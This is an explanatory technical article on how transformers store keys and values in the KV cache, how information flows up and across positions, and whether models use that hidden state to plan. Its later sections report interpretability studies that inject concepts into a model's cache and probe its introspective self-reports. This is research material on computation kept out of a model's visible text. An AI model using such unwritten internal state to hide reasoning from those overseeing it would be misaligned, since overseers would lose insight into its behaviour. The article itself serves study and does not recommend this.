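# How transformers carry hidden computation from one token to the next, and whether they use it to plan ahead

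## What a transformer stores as it writes

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost every current large language model. It writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each new token, the model runs once through all its layers (a forward pass) and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Some results of the model's internal computation also carry over from one step to the next. While processing a token, the model computes many vectors of numbers, called activations, and the software keeps some of these, the keys and values, in the KV cache. The model can use this cache when it processes any later token. It can therefore work something out at one token, write nothing about it, and still have the result available forty tokens later.

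Researchers disagree about whether language models use this route to plan, that is, to settle on a later word and write towards it. A guessing game illustrates the question. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses only with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, but no number fits all three answers. A person would have picked a number at the start and remembered it. The model could store a number too, since results from the first message stay in the cache, but nothing in the architecture forces it to. As Mozer and colleagues point out, a model can play the game without a number by giving answers that agree with its earlier ones. Experiments are needed to find out what a particular model puts into the cache, but we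 can state exactly what the cache can hold, because that follows from the architecture.

### Blocks and the residual stream

The model first looks up a vector for each token in a table. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters, this vector has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of L blocks, also called layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 of them, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each block consists of an attention step followed by a feed-forward step, and each step adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) treats it as the central object of the network, which every component reads from and writes to.

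Each position in the text has its own residual stream. The feed-forward step works on one position at a time, using the same weights at every position. It expands the vector into a larger set of inner activations (14,336 in Llama 3.1 8B), applies a nonlinear function to them and projects the result back down to 4,096 numbers. Only attention moves information between positions. In *information flow in transformers*, the blogger nostalgebraist uses the sentence "Fido is a dog" to show why attention is needed. The token "a" alone doesn't make "dog" a likely continuation, so the model has to fetch the fact that the text concerns someone named Fido from two positions back.

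After the last block, one more matrix turns the residual stream at the current position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns those scores into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one.

### One attention head

A block runs several attention heads side by side, each with its own weights. Write $x_j^{l}$ for the residual stream at position $j$ after block $l$, and $x_j^{0}$ for the vector from the lookup table. A head in block $l$ starts from the output of the block before it, $x_j^{l-1}$. It first normalises this vector, which means dividing it by the root mean square of its entries and rescaling each entry by a learned factor. Call the result $\bar{x}_j^{\,l-1}$. Three weight matrices then give a query, a key and a value:

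$$q_j = R_j W_Q\,\bar{x}_j^{\,l-1}, \qquad k_j = R_j W_K\,\bar{x}_j^{\,l-1}, \qquad v_j = W_V\,\bar{x}_j^{\,l-1}$$

Here $R_j$ is a fixed rotation that depends only on the position $j$ and lets the head take word order into account. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives these formulas for the design that most recent open models share. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual intuition: the query represents the information a token needs, the key represents what a token offers, and the value represents the content it contributes.

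At position $i$ the head compares its query with the key of every position up to and including $i$, and takes a weighted average of the values:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

with $d$ the width of the head. A further matrix maps $o_i$ back to the full width, and the block adds the contributions of all its heads to the residual stream. The feed-forward step then adds its own output, which completes $x_i^{l}$.

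Two features of these formulas make the cache possible. First, the sums stop at $i$, so later text cannot change a key or value that the model has already computed. Second, the model never needs an old query again. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) notes that the output at the current position requires only that position's query, but the keys and values of every position so far.

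### From the prompt to the reply

A transformer answers a question in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it already has the whole prompt, so it processes all the positions in parallel. Every position goes through block 1, then every position goes through block 2, and so on. Each block saves the keys and values of all the prompt tokens. In the second phase, called decode, the model processes one new token per forward pass.

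After prefill on a five-token prompt, each of the L blocks holds five keys and five values per key-value head, and the model has computed probabilities for token 6 from the residual stream at position 5 after the last block. The software samples token 6 from these probabilities, but the cache has no key or value for it yet. In the next forward pass, the model looks up the vector for token 6 and feeds it to block 1, which computes a query, a key and a value from it. Block 1 adds the key and value to its cache, and the query attends over all six positions. After the feed-forward step, the vector moves on to block 2, which does the same with its own cache. Once the vector has passed through block L, every block's cache is one position longer, and the model has its probabilities for token 7.

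Prefill and decode do the same computation in a different order and produce the same keys and values. In training, the full text is available in advance, so the model can process all positions in parallel, which saves a lot of time. This parallel processing is also why a head can read only the entries its own block made, since a head that needed an earlier position's finished output would have to wait for it. Without a cache, the software could rerun the whole text for every new token and get identical keys and values, which is why some researchers regard the cache as saved work more than as memory.

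### What stays and what goes

Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *Bottlenecked Transformers*, write the decode step as a single update. With $C_t$ for the cache after position $t$ and $w_t$ for the token at that position, it amounts to

$$(C_t,\; x_t^{L}) = f(C_{t-1},\; w_t)$$

and the probabilities for the next token depend on $x_t^{L}$ alone. The thing to look at is what the right-hand side leaves out. The final residual stream of the preceding position, $x_{t-1}^{L}$, is not among the inputs. The model used it once, to predict $w_t$, and after that the only trace of it is whichever token the software happened to sample.

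Each block caches keys and values computed from its input. Block 1 computes them from the lookup table alone, so they contain nothing about context. Block 2 computes them from the output of block 1, which has had one round of attention. This continues up to block L, which uses the output of block L−1. The cache therefore includes information from the penultimate block's output, but nothing that the last block adds. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) uses control theory to reach the same result, that the present state and the sampled token fully determine the next state.

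*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* explains that turning $x_t^{L}$ into a token loses information twice, first when thousands of numbers become a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and again when sampling reduces that distribution to one token. An ordinary transformer has no loop that feeds the final hidden vector straight back into the model, but Shibo Hao's team added one to the small language model GPT-2. The resulting model, Coconut, avoids the loss by skipping the conversion into a token (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

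For Llama 3.1 8B, one position leaves behind the following.

| Computed at one position | Numbers | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 1,024 per block | In the cache |
| Values | 1,024 per block | In the cache |
| Queries | 4,096 per block | Gone |
| Inner activations of the feed-forward step | 14,336 per block | Gone |
| Residual stream after blocks 1 to 31 | 4,096 per block | Gone, but the next block's keys and values are projections of it |
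| Residual stream after block 32 | 4,096 | Gone, except for its effect on which token the software samples |

Later tokens can still draw on the results of a feed-forward step, even though its activations are discarded. The step adds its output to the residual stream, and the next block computes its keys and values from that stream. The last block is the exception, because no later block computes keys and values from its output.

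Even the rows that stay in the cache leave out some information. Each block of Llama 3.1 8B turns a stream of 4,096 numbers into 2,048 numbers of keys and values, so the entries of a single block cannot preserve everything in the stream. They omit any part of the stream that lies in directions both projections discard, and normalisation has already removed the vector's overall length. A later block may still record what an earlier one missed, because each block adds to the stream and passes it on. But the output of block L−1 is cached only as a projection, which training has shaped to be useful to the last block's heads.

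### How large the cache is

For each token, the cache stores 2 × (blocks) × (key-value heads per block) × (head width) numbers, where the 2 accounts for keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks, each with 8 key-value heads of width 128, so it stores 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers per token. At the usual two bytes per number, each token takes 131,072 bytes, and a text of 100,000 tokens takes about 13 gigabytes.

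The sampled token can convey at most about 17 bits, because the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens and the base-2 logarithm of 128,000 is just under 17. Reaching that maximum would require all the tokens to be equally likely, but usually a few candidates hold most of the probability. The cache entries for the same position occupy about a million bits, some 60,000 times that maximum.

That ratio overstates the difference, because much of the storage space it counts is redundant. Neighbouring blocks compute their keys and values from nearly the same stream. Laus and colleagues compressed the cache of the instruction-tuned version of this model about 5.8-fold and lost almost no accuracy on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and long documents. Even after such compression, the cache takes up about ten thousand times as much space as the token. The keys and values also follow deterministically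 from the text, so they add no facts that the text lacks, but they hold the results of work already done on it, such as matching a pronoun to its noun or working out a sum that has not yet been written down.

Because the cache takes up so much memory, designers try to shrink it. Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one set of keys and values. The 32 query heads of Llama 3.1 8B share 8 sets, which take a quarter of the storage that one set per head would. Multi-head latent attention, the method in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), caches one short compressed vector per token in each block, plus a small key that carries the position. It then recovers the keys and values of all heads from the compressed vector.

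More recent designs shrink the cache further, and one of them also changes what it holds. The two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compress along the text as well, merging the entries of neighbouring tokens. With a million tokens of context, the larger one needs a tenth of the cache of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model of 40 blocks in which the upper 20 make their long-range keys and values from the output of block 20, or reuse ones already made from it, instead of using their own inputs. Each block still keeps ordinary keys and values for a short window of recent tokens. The long-range part takes 890 bytes per token, less than a hundredth of Llama's figure. As a result, only nearby tokens can directly read a result that first appears in block 30. To reach more distant tokens without being written out, it would have to pass through the windows of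 the blocks above, moving a short distance each time. In the common design, the cache makes results up to the penultimate block's output available at any distance, but not every transformer works this way.

### Reading and changing activations

Researchers mainly use three tools to find out whether a model actually stores a plan in the places where it could. The first is the probe, a small, often linear model trained to read a given piece of information from an activation. The experimenter runs the language model on many texts, records the residual stream at a chosen block and position, and pairs each recording with a label, such as the word that comes five tokens later. The experimenter then trains the probe on some of the pairs and tests how well it predicts the labels of the rest. The probe's score means little without a baseline, because some future words can be guessed from the preceding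 text alone.

Steering means adding a vector to an activation during the forward pass to push the model towards a concept. Oomerjee and colleagues list style, stance and safety among its uses. The effect on the cache depends on where the experimenter adds the vector. A change to the final residual stream affects the next token without changing the cache. A change at a lower block alters the keys and values that the blocks above it compute at that position, and every later token can attend to the altered entries. If the text changes, the model can evidently act on the vector. It is less certain that the model ever produces such a vector by itself, especially if the experimenter had to add a very large one.

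Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different input, so the new vector is one the model actually produces. Qasim and colleagues transplanted the entire residual stream between runs on different tasks and found zero divergence between the patched and original output probabilities at every block. This follows from the formulas, because the residual streams of all positions at one block determine everything that happens above it. A study of planning needs a narrower intervention, such as swapping activations at one position and a few blocks, then checking whether a word much later in the text changes.

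A successful probe shows that an activation contains some information, but not that the model uses it. If a probe can read the rhyme word of the next line from the residual stream at the end of the current line, the model may have already chosen that word and be writing towards it. Or the activation may encode only the topic and sound of the current line, from which a well-trained probe can guess the rhyme, while the model picks the word only when it gets there. The probe would score the same in either case. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change the activation and see whether the rhyme changes too. If it doesn't, the model may still have kept the same information at another position that the experimenter didn't change.

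## How a stored result reaches later tokens, and which layers can read it

Each block reads only its own part of the cache, the keys and values that the same block computed at earlier positions. This limits where a result can go. It can move to later positions and to higher blocks, but never to a lower block. To see why, write $F_l$ for everything that block $l$ does, attention and feed-forward step together. The formulas for attention then reduce to

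$$x_i^{l} = F_l\left(x_1^{l-1},\; x_2^{l-1},\; \dots,\; x_i^{l-1}\right)$$

Every vector on the right side of the formula is an output of the block below, at position $i$ or earlier. So $x_5^2$ can affect $x_6^3$, but not $x_6^2$ or $x_6^1$. More generally, a result that first appears after block $k$ can reach later positions only through block $k+1$ or the blocks above it. *Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures* (Zhang, 2026) describes the same layout as two ordered axes, position and depth. Attention mixes information across positions, and the residual stream carries it across depth by addition.

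In an ordinary transformer, a result computed in a later layer can reach earlier layers only through the sampled token, which enters the next forward pass at block 1. Some experimental architectures add another route.

### A model with four blocks

Suppose a model with four blocks is processing a biography, and at token 5, the word "she", block 2 determines that the word refers to Marie Curie. The finding is now part of $x_5^2$, and block 3 computes a key and a value from that vector and caches them. At token 6, blocks 1 and 2 cannot access the finding, but block 3 can attend to position 5 and copy it into the residual stream at position 6. Block 4 can do so too, as long as block 3 left the finding in place at position 5. The same is true at every later token.

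If the model had needed all four blocks to identify Marie Curie, the result would first appear in $x_5^4$, which never enters the cache. The model could still identify her at a later token, but only by recomputing the result from the text and any partial results the lower blocks had stored.

| Result at token 5 first appears after | Blocks that can read it at later tokens | Blocks spent producing it | Blocks left to use it |
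|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Block 2 | 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Block 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Block 4 | None | 4 | 0 |

The last two columns always add up to four. A result from a later block is more refined because more computation went into it, but the later token has fewer blocks left to work on it.

Block 2 can read token 5 from token 9,000 as directly as from token 6, so distance doesn't use up blocks. Intermediate steps do, because each step's result is stored one block higher than its input. Suppose a four-block model has a fact at token 5 after block 1, and has to combine it with something at token 6, then combine the result with something at token 7. Block 2 can do the first step at token 6, and block 3 can do the second at token 7. Block 4 can then bring the result to token 8, where it can affect the prediction of token 9. The chain ends there because no higher block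 can read block 4's output. A longer text gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but no chain through the cache passes through more than four blocks.

### Why the early blocks have to wait

This looks wasteful because when the model starts on token 6, the cache already holds the most processed results from tokens 1 to 5, but block 1 can't read them.

In *information flow in transformers*, nostalgebraist explains the restriction by treating the model as a program whose memory is divided into numbered regions, about ten in a small transformer and a hundred or more in a very large one. Each region has one cell for every position in the text. The program runs once per token. On each run, it goes through the regions in order, and in each one it writes to the current token's cell, then reads that cell and all the earlier ones. It does this exactly once per region and can't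 use the memory in any other way.

The keys and values of a block 80% of the way through the model can hold the results of much longer calculations than those of a block 20% of the way through. But a later token's run can read them only when it reaches that same block. In nostalgebraist's description, each run seems to lose access to the stored results at the start and then regain it block by block.

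This restriction exists because training processes all positions in parallel. In effect, the computer runs one copy of the program for every position, all in step. The copies all write to the first region, then all read from it, then all compute up to the second region, and so on. By the time a copy needs a result from an earlier position, the copy there has already written it. If block 1 at token 6 could read the output of block 4 at token 5, the copies would have to run one after another, as in recurrent neural networks, the older design for processing text. Training a recurrent network means looping over the positions and, at each position, over the layers, whereas a transformer needs only the loop over layers. nostalgebraist suspects that this difference accounts for most or all of the advantage transformers have over the older networks. The restriction also has to hold during generation,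 because otherwise the model would be running a different computation from the one it learned.

### Counting the routes

The rule still leaves a result many ways to get from one place to another. In 2025 the pseudonymous writer janus, who posts on X as repligate, made much of this in a post called *How information flows through transformers*. The original is on X, and Anima Labs hosts a copy. (Anima Labs is a research institute in San Francisco that janus founded with Antra Tessera in the same year.) The post describes two "information highways", the residual stream running up through the blocks and the keys and values running across the positions. To get to a point $n$ blocks higher and $m$ positions later, information has to make $n$ moves up and cover $m$ positions, in any order. According to janus, this gives

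$$\binom{m+n}{n} = \frac{(m+n)!}{m!\,n!}$$

different routes.

The formula is correct, and one can derive it by looking at the reads. A route that climbs $n$ blocks includes $n+1$ attention reads, one in the starting block and one in each block above it. Together these reads have to cover $m$ positions, and any of them may cover none, in which case the information stays at its position for that block. So the number of routes is the number of ways to divide $m$ steps among $n+1$ reads, which is the expression above. For one block up and two positions across, it gives three:

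- The lower block's read covers both positions, and the information then moves up.
- The lower block's read covers one position, the information moves up, and the upper block's read covers the other.
- The information moves up first, and the upper block's read covers both positions.

The number of routes grows fast with distance. In a model with 32 blocks, information can move up 31 times after the first read. That gives about $10^{30}$ routes across 100 positions and more than $10^{80}$, the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the visible universe, across 5,000. janus infers that a model receives its past states through an astronomical number of different sequences of transformations, and that this redundancy probably helps it reconstruct them. janus even infers that transformers probably experience memory as continuous in time, much as people do.

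Having more routes does not allow a longer chain of reasoning, because every route between two given points passes through the same number of blocks. It does not allow more messages either, because all the routes end in the same residual stream, and a vector of a few thousand numbers cannot hold $10^{30}$ separate messages. If attention passes a fact along unchanged, every route delivers the same fact.

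Most routes also carry very little. In a simplified model with one head per block, counting only what attention passes on, the share that arrives by a given route is the product of the attention weights along it. Since the weights in each read sum to one, the shares of all the routes into a point, from every possible starting position, also sum to one. The average share is therefore one divided by the number of routes. Finding which routes matter for a particular text requires measurement. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) hold the attention weights and similar selections at the values they had in an actual forward pass. This turns the model into a fixed graph, in which one can attribute parts of the output to individual routes.

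### How much a single read can carry

The post by janus also argues that values pass from one position to another without much reduction in size, so they could in principle make nearly everything in the residual stream at a past position available later on. The only bottleneck would be the width of the residual stream, which limits the flow of information between layers as much as between positions.

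In the original design of attention, every head has its own values. With 32 heads of width 128, a block's values come to 4,096 numbers per position, as many as the stream has in a model of width 4,096. Llama 3.1 8B has the same number of heads and the same widths, but it uses grouped-query attention, in which four query heads share each set of values, so each block has only 1,024 numbers for the values at each position. A linear map from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 sends at least 3,072 independent directions to zero, so whatever the stream holds in those directions cannot cross to another position in that block. Query heads that share a set of values can weight the positions differently, but they cannot recover information missing from those values.

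Later blocks can pick up what an earlier one missed, so four blocks with complementary projections could in principle pass on every direction, provided the contents didn't change in between. But the later parts would arrive at higher layers, with fewer blocks left to use them. A head also returns a weighted average over positions, so it delivers a clean copy only when nearly all its weight falls on one of them. For models with grouped-query attention, the route across positions is therefore narrower than the route up through the blocks. How much this matters depends on whether the discarded directions held anything useful, which the widths alone can't show.

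The post's main conclusion is only that the architecture allows a model to report on its own earlier internal states. How models use this ability is a separate question, which Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested in *Latent Introspection* on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 64 blocks. They added a vector for a concept, such as "death" or "programming", in blocks 21 to 42 while the model built its cache for a first exchange. They then removed the vector and asked in a second message whether someone had injected a concept. The wording was the same with and without the injection, so only the cached keys and values could carry information about the injection.

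With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how cached states can influence later computation, including janus's formula for the number of routes, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Detection did not depend on this explanation. A vaguer question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", preceded by meaningless filler text, did better still, with 84% accuracy averaged over trials with and without an injection. When the model had to pick the concept from a list of nine, its internal predictions conveyed up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits, so some information specific to the concept had reached the later token. The signal for "yes" appeared at that token only from about block 48, above the blocks where the experimenters had added the vector. This is consistent with the rule, which would also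 have allowed the signal to appear some twenty blocks earlier.

### Two-step questions as a test of timing

The timing rule predicts that a model can get a two-lookup question wrong even when it knows both facts. This can happen when the second lookup needs the result of the first, but the first finishes after the early blocks that hold the knowledge for the second.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this in six older models. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, an open database of facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from "Imagine" to John Lennon, whom the text never names, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could answer with "Imagine" or "the performer of" left out, since it might be guessing from association. They compared questions the model got right with questions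 it got wrong even though it could answer each half separately.

The researchers used a technique called Patchscopes to find where Lennon first appears. It copies the residual stream from one position and block of the question into a placeholder word in a second prompt. That prompt lists names with short descriptions, so the model continues the pattern by describing whatever the copied activation represents. If it describes Lennon, the activation encoded him. This worked at the last token of "Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and whether it had answered correctly.

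In LLaMA 3 8B, on questions the model answered correctly, the intermediate entity, such as Lennon, first appeared at block 8.9 on average. Information from that position reached the final token of the question at around block 10, and the answer appeared there at block 13.5, as expected if the second lookup depends on the first. On questions the model got wrong, the intermediate entity appeared only at block 11.9, but the transfer showed up at block 7.5, so the final token may have received information from that position before the entity was available there. Part of this contrast may come from the method, because the researchers counted any change in the output as transfer for wrong answers, but only the loss of the correct answer for right ones.

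They tried to fix this with a method called back-patching. They recorded the activation at one position after a late block, ran the same question again, and inserted the recorded activation at the same position in an earlier block. This moves information from a later block to an earlier one, which the architecture cannot do on its own.

| Model | Blocks | Intermediate entity appears at block (right answers) | Same (wrong answers) | Wrong answers repaired, patching at the first entity | Same, patching at the final token |
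|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The repairs are better evidence than the delays, because in two of the six models the intermediate entity appeared slightly earlier on the questions the model got wrong, and in LLaMA 2 7B the delay was only a fifth of a block. But a repair counted if at least one pair of source and target blocks produced the right answer, and a model with 32 blocks has 496 such pairs. The repair rates measure how often a working patch exists, and Biran and colleagues acknowledge that using one in practice would require knowing the right pair in advance. It is also unclear why the patches work. They may give the second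 lookup access to facts stored only in early blocks, or they may give the model more blocks in which to finish.

### What later work made of it

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, reversed the word order. In "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the model reads "mother" before it can know that the question will ask about a spouse, so nothing it stores there can anticipate the second step. Llama 2 7B answered 52.3% of 568 such questions about people correctly, and in 42.4% of cases it gave the intermediate person, here the mother. In these failures, the last token drew heavily on what the high blocks had computed at "mother", when only the last four of the 32 blocks remained. Those four blocks raised the score of the right answer, but they raised the mother's score more. Yu and colleagues conclude that the timing account is partly right: the second step does take place, but it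 starts late and a competing answer scores higher.

Longer questions fit the account less well. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps. With two steps, it found the same order as Biran and colleagues. With four steps, the final answer was readable in Llama 3 8B at the last token from block 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate entity was readable at its own position, at block 5.6. This is consistent with the up-and-forward rule, which limits where a result can travel but not what the model derives it from. It suggests that some answers come straight from associations in the wording, without a chain of lookups. Such early traces seem to matter more in weaker models. Disturbing them hurt the older GPT-J-6B more than disturbing the subject of the question did, while the reverse was true in Llama 3 8B. Liu and colleagues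 note that Patchscopes output from such low blocks is noisy, although the inversion survived their filtering.

The clearest case of a result that comes too late is in models that read images. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, asked 14 of them factual questions about things in pictures, such as which country a glacier is in. They counted only pictures whose subject the model had recognised, but 11 of the 14 still did worse than the corresponding language model did when the question named the subject. In three models of the LLaVA family, which attach an image encoder to an existing language model, probes could not identify the subject well until the middle blocks. By then the computation had passed the early feed-forward steps that the language model uses to recall facts. Copying the output of those steps from the language model into the image model corrected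 35% of the errors.

Venhoff and colleagues found that back-patching repaired only 13%, less than the 16% they got by inserting the language model's outputs at random positions. This is a reason for caution about the higher rates reported in 2024, though the two studies are not directly comparable because Venhoff and colleagues fixed the ranges of blocks beforehand instead of accepting any pair that worked.

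They also let the models reason in writing before answering. A model that writes "Perito Moreno Glacier" gets the name back as ordinary tokens, which enter at block 1 and pass through all the early blocks. Accuracy on pictures rose in 13 of the 14 models, and in 11 of them it rose more than accuracy on the text version. Pixtral-Large (124 billion parameters) went from 56% to 71% on pictures, and its language model went from 68% to 72% on text.

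## Whether the cache is a memory or only saved work

Once a model has written a result down, the result is part of the text, and any later run can start from it. A result that exists only in the cache is harder to classify. Some regard the cache as work that the software saves to avoid repeating it, since the text and the weights determine everything in it. Others regard it as the model's memory of its own earlier processing, since a new token can access earlier positions only through the cache.

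### The case for saved work

If an operator deletes a conversation's cache overnight, the software can restore every key and value in the morning by running the transcript through the model again, and the conversation continues as before. The operator could also move the conversation to another computer by copying only the text. On the view that the cache is only saved work, the text is all that a transformer needs to keep between tokens.

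Qasim and colleagues turned the argument into a proof. The residual streams that enter a block determine its keys and values and everything in the blocks above. At block 1 those streams are just vectors from the lookup table, so the text determines the whole cache. With $H(A \mid B)$ for the uncertainty that remains about $A$ once $B$ is known, and with the weights fixed,

$$H(C_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_t) = 0$$

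Qasim and colleagues call the cache "a speed optimisation and nothing more". They tested this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Each model wrote 30 tokens twice, once with a cache and once by rerunning the whole text for every token, always picking the most probable token. Each model wrote the same tokens both ways, but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache.

They also recomputed keys and values directly from recorded residual streams, and in blocks with ordinary attention the results matched to the last bit. The exception was Gemma 3 4B, a Google model in which 29 of the 34 blocks attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. In those blocks the values matched but the keys did not, because the rotation that marks a key's position is counted from the start of the window. With recomputed entries, Gemma's accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 49.2%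 to 25.0%, about chance. Gemma still wrote identical tokens when it reran the whole text, so the failure concerns this shortcut and not the general argument.

Qasim and colleagues propose storing one residual vector per token instead of the cache, which for Gemma would take 5 kilobytes per token instead of 136. Their proof gives this proposal limited support, because it recovers a block's keys and values from the stream entering that same block. Recovering them from a vector stored at an earlier block requires rerunning the blocks in between. Storing the stream at all 34 blocks would avoid this but take 170 kilobytes per token, more than the cache. The cache is redundant in the sense that it can always be recomputed, but doing so takes extra computation.

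### The case for memory

Rebuilding the cache also recreates the intermediate results in it. If block 2 computed at token 5 that "she" refers to Marie Curie, it will compute this again during the rebuild, and block 3 at token 9,000 will read that result from position 5 as before. Deleting the cache changes when the computation happens, but not which results depend on which. Similarly, a spreadsheet's grand total depends on its subtotals even if the program recalculates all of them from the raw figures whenever someone opens the file.

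vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, who injected concepts into a Qwen model's cache, take this position in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, calling transformers "stateful within a conversation". They acknowledge that a provider can discard and recompute the cache, but argue that this makes no difference to the model when it generates the next token.

If every block in a transformer could read only the lookup-table vectors of earlier tokens, the model would have access to the entire text but to none of the work already done on it. At each new token, it would have to interpret the whole text from scratch in a single pass through its blocks. It would presumably write much worse than an ordinary transformer, because it would lack the earlier work that an ordinary transformer reads from the cache.

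### Two meanings of "state"

The two sides agree on the mathematics. Suppose that in the guessing game, Gemini had stored the number 37 while it read the rules. The transcript would not mention 37, but anyone with the weights could run the model on the transcript again and get the same number. On the saved-work view, the model remembers nothing, because the text and the weights already determine the number. Those who call the cache a memory would say that the model does remember, because its answer to the guess "30" depends on a number it stored earlier and never wrote down.

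People who call the cache a memory and people who call it saved work are using different tests for whether a system has a state of its own. One test is whether the same text could have produced a different state, and for a transformer in normal operation it could not. The other is whether changing a stored entry but not the text would change what the model writes next, and it often would.

The first test is so strict that it would exclude the hidden state of a recurrent neural network, which researchers routinely call a memory. That state is also computed from the text by a fixed rule and could be deleted and recomputed. But a recurrent network overwrites its state at every step, whereas a transformer adds new entries to its cache without changing old ones. Someone who thinks of memory as something a system updates therefore has a reason not to call the cache a memory.

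The second test is the relevant one for planning, because a later word stored in the cache could guide the words before it whether or not the software can recompute it.

### When the window drops old text

The equation above assumes that the software still has the whole text. Long conversations can exceed the limit on how much text a model accepts, and some software then drops the oldest tokens. Suppose a conversation opens by saying that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and much later contains the sentence "She needs an antibiotic." If the software drops the opening, it can either rebuild the cache from the remaining text or keep the entries it already has for that text. With the first $m$ tokens gone, the entries at a later position $j$ in block $l$ are

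$$\text{kept: } g_l(w_1, \dots, w_j) \qquad\qquad \text{rebuilt: } g_l(w_{m+1}, \dots, w_j)$$

where $g_l$ stands for all the computation that leads to that block's keys and values. In block 1 the two versions differ only in the rotation for position, because block 1 works from the lookup table. From block 2 upwards they can differ in content. The kept entries at "She" may still record the allergy, although the remaining words don't mention it. The cache still follows from the full history of the conversation, but it no longer follows from the text that the model has left.

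It is less clear how much usable information survives in this way. In informal tests on Qwen2.5 14B in April 2026, dropping tokens from the start of a prompt hardly changed the values at later positions, and nearly all the change in the keys came from the rotation that encodes position. But when the model continued writing from the kept entries, with the rotation corrected, it soon began repeating itself. Roughly the same happened with kept keys and freshly computed values, while rebuilding the whole cache gave normal text. So the kept entries could not replace freshly computed ones, even though the two were nearly identical by the usual measure of similarity. The tests did not check whether any particular fact from the dropped tokens was still available.

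### A concept that the text doesn't show

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues separated the cache from the text more cleanly in their Qwen experiment. They removed the concept vector before asking the model about the concept, and they kept the wording the same with and without the injection. In this experiment, the text and the weights don't determine the cache, and rebuilding the cache from the transcript would erase the concept.

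The explanatory document that raised detection to 39.9%, with few false positives, also helped the model pick the injected concept from the list of nine. It raised the information recovered from 0.61 to 1.05 bits.

The most informative of the 24 prompts yielded 1.66 bits, spread unevenly over the concepts. With that prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but never "cats" or "bread". A high score for a single concept may partly reflect the model's general preference for that concept. With the explanatory document, the model favored "programming" so strongly that it received 43% of the probability averaged over all nine injected concepts.

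An injection might push the model towards "yes" whatever the question. To check this, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked factual questions with obvious answers, and the injection shifted the model's answers by less than 0.2 percentage points. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect on its answer to the question about injection. But on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the injection shifted answers by up to 25.8 points, and with some prompts this shift was larger than the one on the question about injection. An injected concept may therefore sway the model on questions where its answer is already unstable.

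This weakens the claim that the model recognises the injection, but not the case for the cache as a memory. By the time the model answers, the vector is gone and the text is the same, so even a changed answer about snakes has to come from the cached keys and values.

The answers also understate how much of the signal gets through. Under the most favourable prompts, applying the model's output matrix to the residual stream after blocks 58 to 62 gives a probability of "yes" close to 100% after an injection. The last few of the 64 blocks then lower it. A prompt that helps one model can also reduce another's accuracy. With the explanatory document, Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6% accuracy, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because it reported an injection in 97% of the trials that had none.

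In all of this work, the experimenters inserted the concept themselves. The results show that later tokens can pick up information that the text does not contain, but not that a model stores anything like it during ordinary writing.

### Disowning a planted word

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether models draw on their earlier states by asking a more natural question. Lindsey planted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the reply of one of Anthropic's Claude models, then asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey reran the conversation with a vector for "bread" added to the activations before the planted word, the model called the word intentional and in some cases gave a reason for it. Adding the vector after the word did not have this effect. Claude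 Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the pattern most strongly.

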